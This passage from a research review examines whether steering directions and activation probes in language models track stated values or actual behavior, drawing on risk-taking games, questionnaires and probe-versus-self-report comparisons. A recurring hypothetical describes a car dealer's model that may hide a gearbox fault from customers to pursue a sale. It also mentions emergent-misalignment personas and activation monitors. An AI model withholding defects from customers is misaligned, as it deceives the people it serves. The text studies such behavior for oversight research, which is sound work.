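Kocielnik and colleagues used four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1, OLMo-3 and Ministral-3. One task was the card game from the group's self-report studies, in which the model states how many of 32 cards it would turn over. In the balloon game, it stated how many times it would pump a balloon that bursts at an unknown point. The researchers scored the log-odds that the model would choose more than half the maximum. For the card game, with $k$ as the number of cards, this is

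$$\log \frac{P(k > 16)}{P(k \le 16)}$$

They also gave the models two questionnaires. One was a 44-item Big Five inventory with no mention of risk. People who take more risks tend to score higher on extraversion and openness and lower on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, so the researchers combined the five traits into a risk score, counting the first two positively and the other three negatively. In the other, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income at the horse races.

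The nine methods for building a direction drew on four sources:

| Source | Methods | What the researchers contrasted |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | Telling the model to turn over many cards or very few |
| The model's own choices | 2 | Rounds in which it would turn over many cards or few |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 3 | A person who seeks thrills or one who prefers safety |
| Big Five profiles | 2 | An outgoing, impulsive person or a quiet, disciplined one |

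For the sources that refer to a game, the researchers built one version from the card game and another from the balloon game. They then added each direction to several middle layers at every token:

$$h' = h \pm \alpha\,\sigma\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's activations along it, so $\alpha = 1$ is a push of one standard deviation. The "swing" is the output under the positive push minus the output under the negative one. The researchers divided each swing by the standard deviation of the swings that random directions produced in the same model. For example, if the random swings had a standard deviation of 0.05, a swing of 1.0 would be an effect of 20 control SDs.

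An effect cleared the control if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 control standard deviations from the random average. Each result is an average over 20 conditions that varied the role assigned to the model, the layers steered and how the steering direction was built.

### Descriptions change answers, and choices change choices

The table shows median effects in control SDs. Each game result is one method in one model on one game.

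| Source | Effect on games | Game results that cleared the control | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 0 of 16 | 8.9 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 0 of 24 | 6.6 |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 16 of 16 | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 11 of 16 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |

The effects of directions from the two kinds of description exceeded the control in 31 of 40 questionnaire results and in none of the 40 game results. Steering a model to describe itself as a thrill-seeker therefore didn't make it turn over more cards. Directions from the model's own choices affected the games more than the questionnaires. Their effect on the games, in raw log-odds, was 13.5 times their effect on the questionnaires, while the ratio for the description-based directions was 0.06. If both outputs depended on one representation, as in the linear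 model above, these ratios should have been the same.

Stronger steering didn't close the gap. When the researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 8, the average effect of the description-based directions on the games never exceeded 1.3 control SDs. A few individual effects appeared at high $\alpha$, but some were the opposite of what was intended. For example, Qwen became more cautious in the card game when steered toward risk.

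The researchers also gave the models the same descriptions and instructions as ordinary prompts, which typically had about 11 times the effect of steering at the standard dose. A median of only 15% of the descriptions' combined effect on questionnaires and games was on the games, compared with 51% for task instructions. So weak steering can't be the whole reason descriptions mostly change what a model says.

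The descriptions might change the questionnaire answers just because they resemble the questions. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by building a direction for agreeing with the DOSPERT items. It was almost perpendicular to the direction from their descriptions of risky behavior, with a cosine of at most 0.036. But similar phrasing may still matter, since many descriptions begin "Act as if you're someone who" and the Big Five items begin "I see myself as someone who". One set of personality descriptions also shared a lot of content with the Big Five items.

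### What the model's own choices represent

When a direction was built from the model's own choices in one game, only 7% of its effect carried over to the other, so it may not capture the model's real attitude to risk. For example, a direction built from the balloon game produced a swing of 1.63 in log-odds in that game and 0.03 in the card game.

The way the researchers built the directions may explain this. They ranked rounds of the card game by how many cards the model would turn over, then contrasted the top half with the bottom half. The rounds differed in the number of bad cards and the size of the gains and losses, so the top half probably contained the more favorable rounds. The resulting direction may therefore represent how favorable a round is, more than the model's general tendency to take risks. If so, steering along it would make any round look more favorable without affecting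 the balloon game or a question about skydiving.

To separate these possibilities, a researcher could compare the model's activations when it chooses many cards and when it chooses few in the same round, for example under different assigned roles. For the dealer, the equivalent mistake would be to compare conversations where the model disclosed a fault with those where it didn't. If it mostly disclosed minor faults, the "honesty" direction would partly represent how serious the fault was.

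### Task instructions and large numbers

Only the directions derived from task instructions changed both outputs, exceeding the control in 11 of 16 game results and 24 of 32 questionnaire results. An instruction to take risks in the card game is also an instruction to give a large number, so these directions may control the size of the number the model gives rather than a shared attitude to risk.

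Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions for features that might act as shortcuts, such as large quantities, rating scales and agreement with questionnaire items. They built one by contrasting "Always turn over many cards" with the same instruction for few cards, without mentioning risk. This direction produced a swing of 2.9 in the card game, compared with 1.9 for a direction built from a command to take risks.

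They then removed from each steering vector its components along the 12 shortcuts, and measured how much of the original effect remained:

| Source | Effect on games that remained | Effect on questionnaires that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 32% | 64–66% |
| The model's own choices | 74% | Too weak to begin with |
| Descriptions of risk-takers, Big Five profiles | Too weak to begin with | 64–66% |

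The 32% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 18% to 47%, and another way of averaging gives 14%. On average, the remaining effect didn't exceed the control at any dose. Most of the loss came from the quantity cues, so the effect of task instructions on the games seems to depend mainly on the request for a large number.

This test may remove too much. In both games, taking more risk means giving a larger number, so a direction for large numbers is part of any strategy for taking risks. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended strategy. A choice between a gamble and a certain sum would separate risk from quantity, since the model would answer with a letter.

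### Geometry and removal tests

The directions that changed answers differed from those that changed actions, as expected if separate representations control the two outputs. The average absolute cosine similarity was 0.41 higher between directions that changed the same output than between directions that changed different outputs, which were nearly perpendicular. This comparison excluded directions from task instructions because they changed both outputs.

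The significance test for this result is uninformative. With two directions for behavior and five for self-report, there are only 21 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. All four models had that p-value, which means only that the actual grouping was the most clearly separated of the 21. Some of the similarity within groups also comes from the method, since both directions for behavior came from the same kind of data at the same token.

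A vector's effect can depend on even a slight overlap with another direction. In one case, removing 5% of a task-instruction vector's length reduced its effect by 59%. So Kocielnik and colleagues also removed the components along the description-based directions from the vectors that change behavior. The task-instruction vectors kept 97% of their effect on the games, and the vectors for the model's own choices kept 92%. Most of the effect evidently didn't depend on anything the vectors shared with the description-based directions.

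A stricter test removes the directions from the model's activations at every layer and token, rather than from the steering vector. This also blocks any later computation that uses them. The losses were much larger:

| Effect being tested | Directions removed | Left after removal from the vector | Left after removal from the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions on games | The model's own choices | 92% | 61% |
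| The model's own choices on games | Task instructions | 92% | 40% |
| Descriptions of risk-takers on questionnaires | Other sources that change questionnaire answers, one at a time | 72% | 38% |
| Big Five profiles on questionnaires | Other sources that change questionnaire answers, one at a time | 76% | 32% |

The two kinds of output were also linked. Removing the own-choice directions from the activations cut the effect of task instructions on questionnaire answers to 29%, although the vectors hardly overlap. Kocielnik and colleagues report this result without interpreting it.

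Vectors that start out separate may therefore pass through some of the same processing later. Part of this processing may only serve to produce a number. When the researchers removed the 12 shortcut directions from the activations, steering no longer changed questionnaire answers as intended, while removing 12 random directions left 99% of the effect. But removing the shortcuts also changed the models' answers without steering, so it may have disrupted how the models give ratings in general.

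The results fit separate representations better than a single representation with two readouts, at least for these directions. But the card and balloon games were nearly as separate from each other as either was from the questionnaires, so the gap isn't simply between saying and doing. The prompt explanation may therefore also be partly right, in that each context makes the model respond to different directions.

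### A second way to measure stated values

If other values work like risk-taking, a direction built from descriptions may be another measure of stated values. The dealer's researcher might contrast descriptions of honest and dishonest people, call the result an internal honesty score, and learn roughly what the 6 out of 7 had already shown. Computing the score from activations doesn't by itself show that it predicts what the model tells customers.

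This is a problem for much research on values, because many directions, like those of Yu and colleagues, come from texts that describe a value, and many tests use questionnaires. There is better evidence that directions from models' own answers, like those Han and colleagues used in the MACHIAVELLI games, affect actions.

Agreement between what a model says and what it does is also weak evidence that one disposition causes both, because Kocielnik and colleagues could make the two move in opposite directions.

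However, they tested whether steering along the directions changes behavior, and didn't test whether scores along them predict it. Steering along a direction derived from descriptions might not change behavior, but the score along that direction could still vary with behavior in ordinary conversations if both respond to something else in the text. Their results give reason to doubt that such a score would predict behavior, but don't rule it out.

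Risk-taking may also be an unusually hard case. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study of people in which risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but behavioral tests of risk correlated weakly with the questionnaires and with one another. In the same group's self-report study, models' answers about honesty predicted their behavior in separate conversations much better than their answers about the card game did. A direction for honesty might therefore connect statements and actions better than a direction for risk.

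The models were also fairly small, and each "action" was a single number read from the model's probabilities. In the balloon game, the models put only about 4% of their probability on a bare number, so that score depends on answers they would rarely have written. The study doesn't show what would happen in an agent that makes many decisions in a row and sees their consequences.

### Directions with broader effects

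The preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma-3-27B also comes from a model's own choices, but it affects much more than such choices, including refusals and ethical warnings. On open-ended prompts, it changed what they call the assistant's "stance and willingness". Pushing Gemma the same way along this vector seemed to make it more evil when it played an evil character and more contrary when it played a contrarian. The vector therefore changes both which task Gemma picks and what it says, though Gemma isn't rating itself in these responses.

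A likely reason for the difference is the range of choices used to find each direction. Kocielnik and colleagues used 32 or 60 rounds of a single game, where details of the game can predict the choice. Gilg and colleagues used thousands of tasks from five very different collections, and few features besides how much the model favors a task would predict its choices across all five. When they refitted the direction without one collection at a time, its cosine similarity to the original stayed between 0.71 and 0.96.

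The concept may also matter, because whether something is good or bad affects almost any response to it, while willingness to take risks matters in fewer situations. The models also differed. Steering along a preference vector hardly changed choices in Qwen-3.5-122B, so the result for Gemma may not be typical. A direct test would build a risk direction from many kinds of risky choice, then steer with it on new choices and on a questionnaire, using the same layers and strength for both.

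Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, came closer to such a test. They had Gemma-2-9B choose between two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100 in different proportions. The chosen gamble stayed, a new random one replaced the other, and the model chose again, 3,000 times in all. Suppose the model picks a new gamble $z'$ over the current one $z$ with probability

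$$A(z', z) = \frac{\pi(z')}{\pi(z) + \pi(z')}$$

where $\pi$ measures how attractive a gamble is to the model. If one gamble is three times as attractive as another, for example, the model picks it 75% of the time. Over many rounds, the model then holds each gamble in proportion to its attractiveness, so the record of its choices gives an estimate of $\pi$. The researchers fitted a direction that predicts this estimate from the activations when the model judges how appealing a gamble is.

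This direction strongly changed choices between a gamble and a certain amount, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000. The model answered "A" or "B", so a preference for large numbers can't easily explain the change. A direction derived from lists of words about risk and safety hardly changed these choices, which agrees with the finding that descriptions have little effect on behavior. But a direction fitted to the highest price the model said it would pay for each gamble did change them. A model's statements can therefore be used to find a direction that affects its behavior if they concern the specific choice, much as specific questions predicted behavior better than personality tests did.

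The direction from choices also changed how risky the model rated 150 real-life activities, such as bungee jumping and cheating on an exam. These ratings describe the activities rather than the model, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the split between answers and actions. For example, a model can rate bungee jumping as dangerous and still say that it would go.

Zhu and colleagues also fitted a separate vector at each layer, and steering changed choices most at layer 39 but ratings most at layer 8. They therefore showed that one procedure produces vectors for both outputs, but not that the same vector controls both.

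### Directions from reasons for acting

In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in concrete situations instead of trait descriptions. They wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behavior, such as organization, obedience, modesty and several kinds of risk-taking. Each scenario has two sensible options that differ on one pattern. In one scenario, there are six bags of groceries in a kitchen, and the model can put everything away systematically or take items out as it needs them.

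Questionnaire scores for the same patterns differed from the models' choices by 22.7 percentage points on average. However, rating-scale scores and choice rates are in different units, so this gap doesn't show how well one predicts the other.

The researchers derived their directions, which they call "Behavioral Mode Axes", from prewritten responses to scenarios separate from those used for testing. For each scenario, they compared activations over reasoning for one option with activations over reasoning for the other. Despite their name, the directions don't come from what a model does. They come from text, as directions based on trait descriptions do, but this text contains reasons for acting in a particular situation.

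Steering along these directions had a large effect on choices in seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Without steering, the models chose the target option 21.3% of the time on average. Pushing toward it raised this to 82.7%, and pushing away lowered it to 9.6%. The directions came from scenarios in which the model decides for itself, but they also worked when it gave advice or carried out a task:

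| Situation | Difference between the two pushes |
|---|---|
| The model decides for itself | 79.6 points |
| Advice on everyday matters | 71.6 points |
| Advice on a task | 73.8 points |
| Carrying out a task | 67.4 points |

These directions transferred far better than the own-choice directions in the gambling games, but the new situations were also more similar to the original ones, with the same 20 patterns and the same format of two prepared options. The results suggest that directions derived from written text can change choices if the text is about acting in concrete situations. They don't show whether the same directions change questionnaire answers, or whether the direction for financial risk would make a model turn over more cards.

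Liu and colleagues also built directions from the final responses instead of the reasoning. The two kinds of direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37. In the grocery scenario, both made Llama-3.1-8B leave the food in the bags, but the model gave different reasons. It wrote that it liked being flexible when the direction came from reasoning, and that it wasn't in the mood to unpack and it was no big deal when the direction came from responses.

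A researcher who recorded only the choice would have counted both as the same success. An honesty direction could similarly make the dealer's model mention the gearbox by weakening its tendency to pursue the sale, and the direction might weaken its tendency to tell the truth in the rest of its reply just as much.

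## Do internal measures predict better than statements when both are tested?

No published study seems to have used both a model's statements about its values and an internal score to predict the same behavior. One study collected most of the data needed for this comparison, and several others have compared probes with statements on other subjects, including facts, forecasts and physics problems.

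### Ratings and activations as predictors of the same choices

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) used 5,144 situations from four collections, including everyday dilemmas and conflicts over how to deploy AI. Each situation came with two or five responses. The models rated each response by itself on a six-step scale. In separate prompts, they chose between two responses, with every pair shown in both orders. The researchers also recorded the models' activations during these choices and trained linear probes on them to predict which response the model chose.

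To measure how well the ratings predicted the choices, each pair scored 1 if the model chose the response it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. The median score was 0.728 across the 17 model configurations with enough usable answers, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Among instruction-tuned models, the probes' median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each possible answer) was 0.725 at the last token before the model answered.

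These two figures are nearly the same, but they aren't comparable. Ties pull the ratings' score toward 0.5. If a fifth of the pairs were tied, for example, the ratings would have predicted 78.5% of the rest. The medians also cover different sets of models. And the probes had an advantage, because the researchers trained them on choices from about 3,100 situations but used the ratings as they were.

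The ratings predicted choices more consistently across collections than choice probes did. They did better than chance in all four collections for all 17 configurations. Choice probes trained on one collection and tested on another typically scored 0.121 below a baseline with shuffled labels, even when they used activations from after the model had answered. Probes for the ratings transferred well, so the problem may be that the model answers "A" or "B" and a choice probe has to learn a comparison between two responses from a single activation. It might work better to predict a rating for each response from activations and then compare the two ratings, much as Gilg and colleagues scored each task separately.

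The models also wrote their own responses to the situations and later chose between these and the prepared ones. All 17 configurations that met the study's criteria preferred their own, with a median of 0.790 on a scale from −1 (always the prepared response) to 1 (always their own). Probes applied before the model answered had a median accuracy of 0.500 on these choices, no better than guessing. A model's earlier writing therefore predicted its choices better than the probes did. However, the models may have favored their own style or wording rather than the values they had expressed.

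### Equal training data

Researchers have been comparing probes with direct questions for longer on matters of fact than on values. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using questions such as whether the singer Sting is a police officer. The first method asked the model the question and compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The second used a linear probe, trained on the model's activations to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The table gives the percentage each method got right on three sets of questions.

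| Questions | Model | Asking | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions) | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | No gain |
| | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exams) | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (factual claims) | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | No gain |
| | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe did better in every case, by margins ranging from less than one point to more than 20. On BoolQ and SciQ, though, the model's answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, which is why a weighted average of their probabilities could do better than either.

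The probe was trained on labeled examples, while the models answered without training on the task. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. Much of the probe's lead therefore came from its training data rather than better access to what the model had learned.

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result. Their models judged which of two texts was better, such as two summaries of a news article. To build a probe, they ran the model on each pair twice, ending once with "1" as the answer and once with "2", and used the difference between the activations. With the same number of labeled examples, the probes beat fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at every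 size tested. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to do better than the probes once there is enough data.

They also built a probe without labels by taking the direction along which these differences varied most. This probe did better than asking the model in every case except the smallest Qwen model, so labels can't fully explain why probes do better.

However, this study measured success by agreement with human raters, and a probe that matches human ratings better may be worse at predicting the model's answers. Suppose a model nearly always picks whichever text comes first. A probe that identifies the text people prefer would match human ratings better than the model's answers do, but it would predict those answers badly. Liu and Casper's comparison has the same limitation, because it measured success by agreement with the truth. In the dealer example, we want to know what the model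 will tell the customer, which may differ from what it should say.

### Information the model doesn't act on

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested both internal measures and models' statements in games with hidden information. In one game, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed but unknown strategy. In others, it played a form of poker or tried to identify a player who didn't know a secret word. The researchers asked the models about the hidden information and also trained linear probes to predict it from activations just before each move.

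The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers couldn't use a standard trained probe. They also trained a linear predictor on the game information in the prompt. It came close to the probe only for the opponent's strategy, since predicting that is nearly the same as counting past moves. For quantities that took more calculation, it was near chance. The probes therefore detected something the models had worked out, though a more flexible predictor might have recovered it from the prompt too.

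But the models used this information poorly. In the repeated two-action game, always making the best move given the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random play. Someone who predicted its moves by assuming it acted on the probe's estimate would often have been wrong. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the models' moves much more, but didn't reliably improve their results.

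Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a larger gap between detecting information inside a model and predicting the model's behavior. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced one intermediate result with a wrong number. A probe detected the wrong number with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models. But the same probe predicted which wrong numbers would spoil a final answer that the model otherwise got right about as well as guessing, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. The models' stated confidence was no more useful. It was nearly always at one of two extremes, and the error rates at the two extremes were indistinguishable.

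The researchers had trained the probe to detect wrong numbers, and one trained on such failures might predict them better. So the result doesn't rule out predicting these failures from activations, but it shows why researchers must test a score on the behavior they want to predict.

### Predicting the model's own output

Two studies address the dealer's question more closely because they test predictions of what the model itself does. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast world events from news articles. They removed an article from the model's input and compared the change in the forecast with the change in the written reasoning. They also measured the change in the output of a probe they had trained to estimate whether a forecast was correct.

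Changes in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the forecast, compared with 0.22 for changes in the reasoning. The probe also gave the right direction of change in 84% of cases. In 23% of the cases where removing an article had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning did not reflect that effect.

These figures favor the internal measure, but the probe read activations from the reasoning in both runs. It therefore detected a change already under way, and the dealer wants to know in advance. The researchers also compared the probe with the model's reasoning, which was not meant to describe a particular article's effect. The model might have done better if they had asked it how much its forecast depended on that article.

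The same study suggests a simpler way to predict a long answer. When the researchers forced a larger version of the model to answer before reasoning, it usually gave the answer it later committed to. The dealer's researcher could similarly have the model answer yes or no to whether its reply will mention the gearbox, and wouldn't need to read any activations.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, compared a probe with a wider range of alternatives. They wrote physics problems containing a detail that can't affect the answer, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. Changing the floor area from 10 to 80 square meters cut the probability that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to the correct answer by nearly two thirds. They counted a problem as "sensitive" if changing the detail reduced this probability by about 40% or more, and tried to predict,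 before the model answered, which of 135 problems were sensitive.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.760 |
| The model's uncertainty about the next token | 0.727 |
| Words in the problem | 0.651 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 0.599 |
| A language model's judgment | 0.480 |

In Mishra and colleagues' comparison, the probe had a clear lead over the words and the written reasoning, but it led next-token uncertainty by only 0.033. The next-token predictor applies a classifier, trained on the same labels as the probe, to the model's output probabilities. Mishra and colleagues resampled the 135 problems with replacement 10,000 times and scored both predictors on each sample. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so either predictor could be the better one. The probe's score also comes from the best of 28 layers, without a correction for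 choosing that layer afterwards.

A probe can also be much less accurate than a text-only baseline. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used a probe to predict how an option would have continued if a model had chosen it. The probe was right for 2.0% of the test pairs, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's actual choice was right for 19.5%.

### A fair test for the dealer

Suppose the dealer's researcher collects 1,000 conversations about defective cars. The researcher samples ten replies for each conversation, because a single reply depends partly on chance, and uses the share that mention the defect as the outcome. The people who check the replies shouldn't know the model's answers or its internal scores. The researcher uses half the conversations to fit the predictors and the other half to compare them.

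Kocielnik and colleagues found that questions about the specific behavior worked better than personality questions, so the researcher should show the language model the same service record and customer message in a separate conversation and ask how likely it is to mention the defect. If the probe learns from 500 labeled conversations, the researcher should also use those 500 to fit a second model that predicts behavior from the answers. The answers could then still be useful even if they always overestimate the language model's honesty by the same amount.

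The text-only baseline could be another language model fine-tuned on the same 500 conversations. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of models' numerical reports about their own states, points out that activations can't contain more information about a task than the input does. Any advantage they have over the text is therefore that the information is easier to extract. If a text-only predictor matches the probe, the dealer has no practical reason to read activations.

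A probe could beat another model's predictions without depending on what the model computes as it prepares its reply. To check for this, *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) compares activations from the original run with activations from the same model in other states. It cites an experiment in which probes given only a model's activations on descriptions of the people and things in a question could predict whether the model would answer correctly. For the dealer, this control might use activations from the model reading a short description of the car. If these predict disclosure as well as activations from the original run do, the probe may only be detecting which cars the model tends to be honest about.

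Finally, the test should include situations unlike those in the training data, such as a landlord's model answering questions about a damp apartment. Both predictors may do worse there, and which one does better could change. In the physics study, the probe's AUROC was 0.750 on areas of physics that the researchers had left out of training, but this was not statistically distinguishable from the results with shuffled labels.

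### What each predictor adds

The better predictor isn't the only one worth having, because each may contain information that the other lacks. Suppose that disclosure correlates at $r_V = 0.25$ with the model's statement and at $r_I = 0.40$ with the internal score, and that the two predictors correlate at $r_{VI} = 0.30$ with each other. The share of the variance in disclosure that they explain together is

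$$R^2 = \frac{r_V^2 + r_I^2 - 2\,r_V\,r_I\,r_{VI}}{1 - r_{VI}^2} = \frac{0.0625 + 0.16 - 0.06}{0.91} \approx 0.179$$

Alone, the statement explains 6.25% of the variance and the internal score explains 16%. Together they explain 17.9%, less than the sum because they overlap.

| Already known | Added | Gain in variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Internal score | 11.6 points |
| Internal score | Statement | 1.9 points |

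It takes less data to show that adding the internal score to the statement improves prediction than to show that the score predicts better than the statement. With 200 test conversations, the 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations would run from about 0 to 0.30, so the statement might predict just as well. With 500, the interval would narrow to about 0.05 to 0.25. But even with 200, a gain of 11.6 points from adding the internal score would be far too large to attribute to chance.

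The gain from combining the two predictors also depends on how strongly they correlate. If they correlated at 0.625, the statement would add nothing to the internal score, even though it still correlated with disclosure at 0.25. An honesty direction built from self-descriptions could instead add almost nothing to the statement. If its score and the statement each correlated with disclosure at 0.25 and with each other at 0.95, the score would add less than 0.2 percentage points of explained variance.

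Some evidence suggests that internal measures can share little information with models' statements. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studied models made more broadly harmful by further training on a narrow task. Probes could detect both harmful behavior and the models' assessments of themselves, but along nearly perpendicular directions. A score along the behavior direction might therefore contain information that the self-assessment doesn't. But scores along perpendicular directions can still be correlated if the activations tend to vary along both at once, so researchers would have to measure how much information they share.

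The physics study shows how such a test works for a binary outcome. Mishra and colleagues combined nine measurements that didn't use activations, such as uncertainty and prompt length, and got an AUROC of 0.705. Adding activations raised it to 0.772. The 95% interval for the gain was −0.001 to 0.137, so activations probably helped, but the gain falls just short of statistical significance. None of the nine measurements came from asking the model directly, so the result doesn't show how much activations would add to a prediction based on the model's statements.

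### Testing strength as a moderator

The strength hypothesis needs a different test. Its interaction equation links how often a model acts on a value ($B_j$) to the model's rating of the value ($V_j$) and the separability or steerability of the value's direction ($S_j$). Rearranged, it shows how the effect of the rating depends on strength:

$$B_j = a + c\,S_j + (b + d\,S_j)\,V_j$$

Suppose ratings, separability and behavior are all measured in standard deviations from their averages, with $b = 0.20$ and $d = 0.15$. For a value of average separability, a rating one standard deviation higher goes with 0.20 standard deviations more of the behavior. This rises to 0.35 for a value one standard deviation above average in separability and falls to 0.05 for a value one standard deviation below. Ratings would then be nearly useless for predicting behavior when a value is poorly encoded, though still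 useful for cleanly encoded values.

The studies of separability and steering described earlier can't show whether $d$ is positive, because they didn't include the models' ratings of the values.

If $V_j$ and $S_j$ are unrelated and $c$ is zero, an interaction of this size explains only about 2% of the variance in behavior. A study would then need roughly 330 independent data points for an 80% chance of detecting it, but Schwartz's theory has only ten values. Errors in measuring ratings and separability compound when the two are multiplied, so if 30% of the variance in each measure were noise, the study would need about twice as many data points. Testing many models would add less independent data than the number of models suggests, since the ten models in the study by Huang and colleagues made almost identical choices.

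Researchers who use steerability to measure strength should estimate it on different tasks from those they use to measure behavior. Otherwise, a task on which the model is easily swayed could affect both measurements.

Even a clearly positive $d$ would have another possible explanation. Some values are easier to describe than others. Their examples would separate more cleanly, the questions about them would be less ambiguous, and it would be easier to tell which actions express them. Ratings would then predict behavior better for the more separable values, even if the model didn't hold those values more strongly. To check this, researchers could measure how well a separate text encoder distinguishes the same examples, call this $T_j$, and add it to the equation:

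$$B_j = a + b\,V_j + c\,S_j + d\,V_j S_j + e\,T_j + f\,V_j T_j$$

If $d$ fell to about zero with these terms included, the clarity of the examples would be enough to predict which ratings to trust. If $d$ stayed positive, the model's own activations would contain information about the strength of its values that the text encoder didn't capture.
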